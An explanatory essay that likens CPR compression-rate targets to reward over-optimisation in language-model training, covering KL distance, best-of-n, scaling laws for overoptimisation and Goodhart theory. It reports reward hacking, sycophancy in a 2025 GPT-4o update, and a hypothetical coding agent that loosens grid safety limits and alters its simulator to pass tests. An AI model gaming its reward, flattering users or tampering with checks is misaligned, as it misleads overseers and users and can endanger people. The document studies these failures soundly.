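This part of the CPR story most resembles optimising a metric. Researchers noticed that patients did better with more compressions, mostly in data where rescuers had given too few. Guideline writers turned this finding into a minimum rate, which instructors taught and devices displayed. Rescuers then had a visible number and a clear penalty for falling below it. Under the American wording or the Seoul metronome, little discouraged them from going too fast, so some were likely to do so.

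But a minimum is a weaker incentive than a reward score. A rescuer who compresses at 105 a minute has already met the minimum and gains nothing more by reaching 140. The only reason to go faster is to keep a safety margin, which depends on how unsteady the rescuer's pace is, so the overshoot should be limited to perhaps 10 or 20 a minute. Reinforcement learning has no such stopping point, because a higher reward always counts as better. Rescuers also don't try thousands of ways of compressing and keep whichever gives the highest number.

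Stress could instead explain the overshoot. Someone trying to save a dying person is likely to hurry whatever the guideline says, and rescuers also went too fast under the older guideline of "about 100", so a minimum target isn't necessary for overshoot. The Birmingham students are better evidence that targets matter, since they all took the same kind of exam on a manikin, but the share who went too fast rose by only about three percentage points.

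None of these studies shows that the overshoot caused deaths. The students performed CPR on manikins. In Seoul, only one of the 60 patients survived to leave hospital, too few for a comparison. In Osnabrück, hearts restarted in 45% of patients without a sensor, 57% with a silent sensor and 50% with prompts, but these differences were not statistically significant. Slowing the crews from 128 to 119 compressions a minute may have helped some patients, but the evidence of harm above 120 is so uncertain that it may have made no difference.

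## How reward over-optimisation is measured and where the peak falls

Reinforcement learning has no built-in stopping point, so researchers have to find out where it stops helping. During training, they measure how hard they have optimised the language model and how good its answers really are. Neither quantity has an obvious unit, whereas people can count the equivalents in CPR, which are compressions per minute and survival.

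### KL distance as a measure of optimisation pressure

Researchers usually measure optimisation pressure by KL distance, which developers also penalise during RLHF. Its unit is the nat. At a KL distance of 1 nat, the answers an optimised system gives are typically 2.7 times as likely as they were under the starting model, and at 2 nats, 7.4 times as likely.

OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the measure using best-of-n, perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy. The language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This changes the mix of answers that users see without changing the language model, and the KL distance between the original mix and the new one has an exact formula.

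To derive it, rank all possible answers by proxy score and give each a position *u* between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of *n* lands at *u* with density n × u^(n−1), because any of the *n* answers could be the best and the other n − 1 must all rank below it. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this density among the chosen answers. Since log *u* averages −1/n for them, the result is

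KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the better of two answers gives a KL distance of 0.19 nats, and choosing the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers, so best-of-n soon becomes impractical for heavy optimisation. The formula also assumes that the model never repeats an answer. If a model always wrote the same answer, the distance would stay at zero no matter how many were sampled.

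Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n because it changes the model itself, and each step builds on the last. In the settings OpenAI had studied by 2022, such as summarisation, it typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to get that far.

KL distance is a good scale for following one method but a poor one for comparing methods, because a nat need not bring the same improvement under each. A model can drift towards phrasings that don't affect its score, which adds KL distance without any real optimisation. A small, well-aimed change can improve the score while adding little KL distance.

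### From human judges to a gold reward model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early curve based on human judgements. Researchers trained several models to summarise Reddit posts, optimising some much harder than others against the same reward model. One of the models was about 250 nats from its starting point. Paid labellers then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to the labellers' preferences.

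The same project also showed that optimising a worse proxy stops improving quality sooner. It used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, an older automatic score based on how much wording a summary shares with a reference text. Quality peaked earlier and at a substantially lower level than with optimisation against a reward model.

Curves like these are expensive to measure because every point needs many human comparisons. To avoid this expense, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated this model's score, called the gold reward, as the truth.

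The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward throughout. In their main experiments, they left out the usual KL penalty.

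Gold reward was measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, with the starting model's average set to 0. With both methods, the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, forming an inverted U with far more data points than human labelling would have allowed.

### The two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues described the curves using *d*, the square root of the KL distance. For small changes, KL distance grows with the square of the change, so *d* is closer to an ordinary distance. If *R* is the gain in gold reward, the formulas are

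best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain.

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d* = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the peak's position.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so d* = exp(α/β − 1). At that point the bracketed term in the formula equals β, so the height is βd*.

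Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for some proxy under best-of-n. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Answers per prompt | KL distance (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The gold reward peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 answers per prompt. By d = 4 the gain is gone, so a developer who picked the answer the proxy scored highest out of 24 million would do no better than someone who took the first answer. But the peak is broad. Choosing from 16 answers gives 90% of the maximum gain and choosing from 1,000 gives 95%, so a developer with these constants wouldn't need to find the peak exactly.

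The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually. Its gain returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL distance of the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. But its peak is harder to locate because its position depends exponentially on α/β. With α at 1, the peak is at 7.4 nats if β is 0.5 and at 20 nats if β is 0.4. For best-of-n, the same 20% cut in β, from 0.25 to 0.2, moves the peak only from 4 to 6.25 nats.

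The reinforcement learning formula must also be wrong near the start, where it gives an infinitely steep slope. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the problem, but that version predicted later results substantially less well.

The fall in gold reward is visible in the measurements themselves, because the experiments continued well past the peak. If the data had stopped near the peak, a good fit would be weak evidence of a decline, because both formulas must eventually turn downwards when β is positive, just as a quadratic fitted to survival data must.

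The best-of-n formula also predicted results collected after it was chosen. The researchers chose it when they had data only up to 1,000 answers per prompt, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the gold rewards well in a later experiment with up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula was tested less strictly. The 2023 published version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that the researchers chose it after seeing all the data. They then fitted its constants to the early part of each curve and checked how well it predicted the rest.

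### What moves the peak

Larger proxies can be optimised further before the gold reward starts to fall. In the reinforcement learning experiments, α was almost the same for every proxy, while β fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of proxy size. Under the formula, a smaller β makes the peak later and higher, if the peak lies beyond 1 nat. Because the trend was regular, Gao and colleagues could predict how high the gold reward would peak for a proxy of a given size.

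Training the proxy on more data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test error of 0.693. Repeating the same data did not help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test error of 0.684, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

The size of the language model being optimised had little effect on the peak's position. In a comparison of models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This is surprising, because a more capable model might be expected to exploit the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only two model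 sizes, both small by current standards.

When optimisation is measured by KL distance, the results depend heavily on the method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. A stopping point in nats from a best-of-n experiment would therefore be misleading for a reinforcement learning run, even with the same proxy. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL distance, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

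### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data as neatly as the effect of proxy size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule for it. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL budget, meaning the largest KL distance the developer allows, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

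√min(log M, K)

The rule comes from a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply to anyone choosing an answer, the first of which comes from the budget. Moving *K* nats is roughly enough to pick the best of e^K answers, and the best of *N* draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. The gain is therefore at most σ√(2K).

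The amount of comparison data sets the second limit. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers and provide no information about any others, so a developer who picks an answer outside the comparisons can expect only average quality. If only a fraction *p* of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt, the developer is in effect choosing among about 2*pM* candidates, so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)). The lower of the two limits applies. The paper also proves that, with suitably chosen comparisons, a developer can come within a constant factor of these limits.

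Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that any value of *n* achieved. They repeated the analysis with an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which gives more weight to high-scoring answers, and got very similar results.

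For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak height, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Additional comparisons therefore clearly brought steeply diminishing returns in this experiment. The evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the same proxy, and it fitted very slightly better than √log M when the researchers made about a third of the labels wrong. For the two larger proxies with accurate labels, however, √log M fitted significantly better.

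In practice, the KL budget should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one risks over-optimisation without any further gain. If 1% of the compared answers are relevant to a typical prompt, the budget would be about 5.7 nats with 30,000 comparisons and 8.0 with 300,000. Best-of-n sampling reaches those budgets at roughly 800 and 8,000 answers per prompt. With ten times as much data, the developer can therefore sample ten times as many answers, but the limit on the gain rises by only 18%.

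Those numbers show how the stopping point should move, but a particular developer can't use them to find where to stop, because nobody can determine *p* from a dataset and the theory fixes the budget only up to constants. The experiments also tested the peak's height but not its position. Still, the advice fits the earlier best-of-n formula quite well. Under that formula the peak's height is αd*/2, so if α stayed constant, a height that grows as √log M would imply that the peak's KL distance grows as log M.

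The new rule doesn't describe a decline, though. √min(log M, *K*) stays flat once *K* exceeds log M, because the rule gives the best gain the data allow, and an ideal developer can always leave part of the budget unused. Real proxies make errors that further optimisation can exploit, so true quality may fall below this limit. The 2026 rule is therefore most useful for deciding how much optimisation is worthwhile, and the 2022 formulas for estimating how much quality is lost by going too far.

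### Where the peak falls in other kinds of training

The same shape appears even when developers don't train a separate reward model. In direct preference training, they adjust the language model itself to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summarisation, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings for how far each model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat those in the dataset.

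Quality rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. The models allowed to move furthest did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model showed over-optimisation almost immediately, while the largest showed little or none with one of the three methods. Size may matter more here than in the earlier experiments because the model being trained also serves as the proxy.

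The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. These data support a hump but don't determine its exact form. The choice of formula matters most for predictions far beyond the measured range.

In more recent reinforcement learning experiments, the gold reward levelled off after its peak. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models for 600 steps with a KL penalty and scored them with two gold models. In one run, the gold reward peaked at step 370, then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. Across the main combinations of model and proxy, 41% to 66% of the final proxy gain had no matching gain in gold reward, but the gold reward never ended more than 0.1 standard deviations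 below its peak.

The penalty probably explains the difference, because it limits how far the model can move. The gold reward fell by 0.067 standard deviations in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, and by at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties. A developer who sees a plateau may therefore have stopped short of the decline. Even at the plateau, the proxy score greatly overstates the improvement.

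Peaks can also come much earlier. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 44% and then to 33% over its first 45 training steps, while its reward rose. The logged KL distance was still below 0.01 nats. Some training software reports KL distance per token (a word or part of a word). If this log did too, the distance for a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats, still well below the 10 nats OpenAI had typically reached. A KL limit that is safe in one project could therefore be far too high for another.

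*SimHack* (2026) uses a few completed training runs to predict when reward hacking will begin in a new one, measured in training steps rather than KL distance. Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Its onset is defined as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled attempts involve it. In coding tasks, the median error was 11.3%, so if hacking began at step 400, a typical forecast would miss by about 45 steps. But true quality may peak well before half of the attempts involve hacking, so stopping at the onset would be late.

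### When the judge is also a model

The gold reward makes these experiments affordable, but it is also their main weakness. Researchers can measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far either departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which got −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one that described a pothole as a structural vulnerability, and the gold model gave this 0.55, more than it gave the correct answer.

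The example shows that individual questions don't follow the smooth average curve, and that some answers counted as improvements in the experiment would look like failures to a person. The published version of the paper warns that the method gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. With human judges, true quality might therefore peak earlier or fall faster than the formulas suggest.

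The two gold models that Wang and colleagues used agreed with each other on 91.4% of a set of test pairs, and two judges from an unrelated family of models agreed with the gold reward on about 86%. The plateau is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one gold model. However, language models from different companies may share biases that people don't have, such as a preference for confident prose.

Human ratings support the beginning of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proved that under an idealised form of light optimisation, the gain is initially A√KL + B × KL. This has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. They estimated both constants from a sample of human ratings before any optimisation, then predicted how human-rated quality would change on other items.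 Including the B × KL term made the predictions more accurate across several datasets, among them summaries and translations.

The test stopped at 0.10 nats, about half the KL distance produced by choosing the better of two answers. A negative B in that range shows that gains are starting to shrink, but not that they will ever become losses. Evidence that human ratings decline has to come from much heavier optimisation, as in the 2020 summarisation experiment, which used an early reward model and a single task.

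## When more optimisation lowers true quality and when it does not

Experiments with gold models and human judges show that true quality can peak and then fall under heavy optimisation of an imperfect proxy. Depending on the proxy's errors, true quality can instead keep rising, level off, fall from the start or drop suddenly after a long stable stretch.

### Errors that never cause a decline

Some errors make no difference. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, considers a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. If a reward model scores every answer two points too high, it still ranks them correctly. Best-of-n then picks the same answer as it would with the true scores, and the error adds no incentive in reinforcement learning to favour one answer over another.

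Random noise does reduce the benefit. Suppose the proxy score X̂ is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow bell curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the expected true quality of an answer whose proxy score is x̂:

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true quality. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of true quality, it has four times the variance, so the fraction is one fifth. True quality then still rises with the proxy score, but on average by only a fifth as much.

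This kind of noise therefore can't explain why the gold reward fell in OpenAI's experiments. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. On their interpretation, noise limits α, the initial rate of improvement, while extremal errors account for most of β, the constant that makes the curve turn down.

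### Where the errors have to be

For true quality to decline, the proxy must overrate the answers that optimisation favours. A short formula makes this precise. In training with a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal result is to multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescale the total to 1. A smaller λ means harder optimisation. As 1/λ grows, average true quality changes at the rate

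Cov(true quality, reward)

where the covariance covers the answers that the model currently gives. While better answers tend to get higher rewards, the covariance is positive and quality improves. Quality stops improving when the covariance reaches zero, and falls if it becomes negative. A proxy can be accurate on the starting model's answers and still fail later, because training changes the answers that count.

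*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that human raters liked.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

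The worst answer, C, earns the highest reward, but the starting model rarely gives it. Gans calculates that average true quality is 0.743 before training and approaches 0.4 as λ approaches zero. In between, quality rises to a peak and then falls.

| λ | KL distance (nats) | Share of answer C | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
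| 0.035 | 0.60 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 10% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A because A's reward is 0.14 higher, and this also improves quality. Once B has almost disappeared, the reward can rise further only if C replaces A, which adds 0.02 to the reward and lowers quality by 0.5. Below a λ of about 0.0083, the trained model is worse than the starting model.

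Best-of-n has the same problem. Average quality peaks at 0.844 when the developer chooses from four answers. With 19 or more, C appears so often that average quality would be higher if the developer took the first answer.

The decline disappears if C's spurious feature is 0.9 instead of 1.0, which lowers its reward to 0.60, just below A's. More optimisation then always raises true quality, towards a limit of 0.9. Before training, the correlation between reward and true quality is 0.88 in the original example and 0.91 in the altered one, so a developer who checks only that correlation would have almost no warning that quality declines in one and not the other.

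### How large the errors can get

Even errors unrelated to quality can cause it to decline if very large errors are common enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. They find that what happens to the goal as selection on the measure becomes stricter depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer.

The table below applies their approach to answers whose true quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The error has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every column. Under the power law, error density falls as x^−3.5 with error size *x*, so very large errors are far more common than under the other two distributions.

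| Answers kept, by measured score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 1 in 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

As selection gets stronger, average true quality keeps improving if the measure's errors are normal, levels off if they are exponential, and peaks and then falls if they follow a power law. Before selection, all three measures have the same correlation with true quality, about 0.94. When the developer keeps the top tenth, the power-law measure gives slightly higher average true quality than the other two.

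The exponential plateau begins once the cut-off is above the best possible true quality. Every answer then needs a positive error to pass. Raising the cut-off further reduces the numbers of good and bad answers that pass by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same.

When errors follow a power law, an answer needs such a large error to pass a very high cut-off that its true quality hardly matters. The answers that pass are therefore close to a random sample, and their average quality falls back towards 0.50. All the gain from selection disappears, but average quality doesn't fall below where it started.

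Heavy tails aren't always bad. If true quality has a heavier tail than the error, the very highest scores mostly belong to answers that really are exceptional. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and true quality among the top-scoring answers then approaches 1.

In their worst case, the error need not be independent of the goal. If the error has its heaviest tail where the goal is very low, stricter selection favours those cases, and the expected goal can fall without limit. This can happen even if the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

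*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) explores such dependence further and distinguishes three versions of the law. In the benign version, the measure and the goal become uncorrelated among the top scorers, but the goal still rises towards its maximum. In the weak version the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong version it falls to its minimum. The labels have changed since 2024, when "strong" meant any harm from further optimisation. The power-law column above is strong in the older sense but weak under the newer formal definition, because quality falls back to 0.50, not to zero.

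When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, dependence changes only the slope. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, each extra point on the measure changes the expected goal by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.25, each extra point on the measure raises the goal by 0.80 points when the goal and the error are independent. The gain falls to 0.68 if *c* is 0.4 and rises to 1.33 if *c* is −0.4. Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal to vary more than the error, which keeps the slope positive. Without that condition, the slope can be negative. If *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and *c* is −1.5, every extra point on the measure lowers the goal by a quarter of a point from the start. The relation is a straight line when the variables are normal, so the goal can rise or fall as the measure increases, but it cannot rise to a peak and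 then fall.

Dependence between the error and the goal can also reverse the rule that heavier-tailed errors are worse. In their second case, the largest errors occur when the goal is close to its minimum of zero. Selection then drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. When the cut-off is already high, doubling it divides the expected goal by 4 under one power law and by 8 under another with a lighter tail.

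*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results that matter for developers who rely on a KL penalty. If the reward error has a light tail, loosening the penalty can raise true utility without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, some trained models earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

The penalty fails because a few answers with very large errors can raise the average reward a lot while adding little KL distance. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/x², so that one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. A model that gives answers with errors that large 0.1% of the time gains at least 1,000 points of average reward, at a KL distance of only 0.02 nats. The other 99.9% of its answers are unchanged, so its true quality hardly moves. If the chance were e^−x, a one-in-a-trillion error would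 be about 28 points, and giving such answers 0.1% of the time would add only 0.03 points.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed errors. If OpenAI's proxies did too, rare enormous errors probably didn't cause the decline in true quality, and light-tailed errors independent of true quality would not have caused it either. More likely, the errors depended on the kind of answer, as in the three-answer example. Kwa and colleagues warn that future reward sources could have heavier-tailed errors.

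A large proxy gain can fail to improve true quality even when no scores are extreme. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic judge checked a model's reasons for its decisions. A change to the model's prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show whether further changes of this kind would eventually have done harm.

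### How many times the curve can turn

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) try to narrow the possible curves for best-of-n and some related methods to four, in which true quality improves steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They call the rise and fall an inevitable property of these methods, which is misleading because their list includes steady improvement.

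Their theorem, as stated, allows at most one turning point for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, but it does not hold for all such rewards. Suppose true quality is 0 for the worst half of answers by proxy score, 1 for the next 49%, 0 for the next 0.99% and 1 for the top 0.01%. Average quality then rises from 0.49 for a single answer to 0.93 for the best of 6, falls to 0.06 for the best of 500 and rises again to 0.99 for the best of 50,000, so the curve turns twice.

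For best-of-n, the theorem holds if true quality, plotted against proxy rank, changes direction at most once. That seems a reasonable assumption for a proxy with a single main weakness, but it isn't guaranteed. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical work with log-normal errors, whose tail is lighter than a power law's but heavier than an exponential's, the goal appeared to rise, fall and then rise above its first peak. They caution that the calculation may be unreliable and that they have no proof.

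Khalaf and colleagues also measured actual curves. In a controlled test, they generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy perfect except among the answers it scored highest, where a higher proxy score meant lower true quality. As they sampled more answers, the average true reward rose and then fell. Even when the disagreement affected only the top 5% of answers, a softer selection rule beat best-of-n by about 10% once they sampled about 50 or more answers.

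In a more realistic test, they trained proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. This gave a dose-response curve for each proxy, with the number of answers as the dose. They could find the best number of answers directly where the gold reward peaked. The gold reward was again a model's judgement, and the language model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

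### What extreme optimisation might do

Selecting among a chatbot's answers can do only limited damage, because the starting model must be able to write the selected answer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an extremely capable agent that acts in the world and maximises a fixed reward for outcomes.

They compare two uninformed agents. One acts at random, achieving little and doing little damage. The other is highly skilled and maximises an arbitrary reward, so it could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two agents' results. On this account, skill causes the catastrophe, because a clumsy agent with the same reward would be safe.

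Their hypothetical example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to make the code still pass. The agent scores well on both measures, but the risk of a huge blackout grows.

The main theorem gives a minimum for how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

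information ≥ D / p

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. *D* grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If *p* is tiny, the designer has to describe a great many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will be impossible in the environment where the agent works.

Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether the required information is prohibitive. Suppose *p* is one in a billion, the safety threshold is 0.5, and skilful pursuit of an arbitrary reward scores about 0.01. *D* is then about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which developers could supply. The requirement becomes prohibitive if acceptable outcomes are far rarer, as Marklund and colleagues believe. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer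 might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Language models generalise in much messier ways, which could make the true requirement much smaller. The theorem applies only when the designer fixes the reward in advance, so it doesn't cover systems that keep learning what people want.

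A second result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimisation. Under a mild condition, even a small amount of information is enough for some proxy to improve on doing nothing, provided that the agent stays close to its starting behaviour. If the conditions of both theorems hold, true quality under such a proxy first rises and eventually becomes catastrophic, so some intermediate level of optimisation must be best. The theorems don't locate that level or show how sudden the fall would be. The work is purely theoretical and includes no measured dose-response curve.

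### Sudden failures

Most of the curves so far fall gradually, which gives a developer some chance of noticing. The three-answer example can also produce something close to a jump. Suppose answer C starts with a probability of one in a billion, and A and B with about 50% each. Average quality reaches 0.90 at a λ of 0.02 and is still 0.90 at 0.0013, after a fifteenfold increase in optimisation pressure, but at 0.0009 it is 0.45. Although the formula is smooth, a developer who tested every setting down to 0.0013 would see no sign of trouble. In a real training run, the model would also have to produce C by chance before training could reinforce it, so the timing of the drop would be even harder to predict.

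In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on tasks such as traffic control with rewards that only approximated the true aim. They varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of their neural networks. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. In some settings the change was sudden, and Pan and colleagues called it a phase transition.

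In one of Pan and colleagues' traffic tasks, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The proxy rewarded a high average speed, while the true aim was a short average journey time. Smaller networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, because merging would have slowed the more numerous cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never got anywhere, so the average journey took longer. The study measured true reward at several levels of capability, which gives a kind of dose-response curve. However, the dose was capability rather than KL distance, and the agents were tiny compared with current language models.

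On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The change was sudden for users, but no one knows what the underlying curve looked like.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so ratings can rise when the advice gets worse.

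In early tests, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead with the release. Like the new reward, the user trial relied on what people liked at the time, so it could miss much the same problems.

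This is good evidence that a proxy can mislead a major developer, but it doesn't provide a dose-response curve. OpenAI compared one update with the previous model, and the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. To find a curve, the company would have needed to train versions with different weights on the user ratings and measure sycophancy in each. Quality might have peaked at a small weight, or any weight might have made the model worse.

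Comparing how often different finished models cheat on tasks wouldn't produce a dose-response curve, because the models also differ in size, training data, rewards and safety training. A low cheating rate could come from a better reward, lighter optimisation or training against cheating. To isolate the effect of optimisation pressure, a tester would have to vary it while holding the rest fixed.

### Which conditions produce which curve

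| True quality under more optimisation | Sufficient condition | Dose-response evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Constant error, or independent normal error | None needed for the proofs |
| Plateau | Independent exponential error | Theory; Wahi's case has only two points |
| Peak, then decline | The proxy is useful at first but overrates the answers that heavy optimisation favours | Measured for best-of-n and reinforcement learning |
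| Immediate decline | Better answers already tend to score lower at the start | Theory |
| Apparent jump | A bad strategy scores very well but is extremely rare or beyond the system's ability at first | Measured by Pan and colleagues against capability |

One proxy can produce several of these patterns in turn. In the example with a one-in-a-billion hack, quality rises, stays level across a wide range of settings and then collapses. Measurements that stopped early would show a steady gain, and those that went a little further would show a plateau. Either result would be accurate for the range tested, but nobody could safely extrapolate beyond it without knowing which answers the proxy overrates and how hard the system must search to find them.

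## Comparing the two curves part by part

Experiments have shown a decline under heavy reward optimisation more clearly than any study has shown a decline above 120 compressions a minute. The two curves also have different parts.

| Part | CPR | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| What increases | Compression rate | Optimisation pressure, usually measured by KL distance |
| What people watch | The rate, and sometimes end-tidal CO2 | The proxy reward |
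| What they want | Survival with good brain function | Answers that are really good |
| What does the pushing | A rescuer or a machine | Reinforcement learning or best-of-n |
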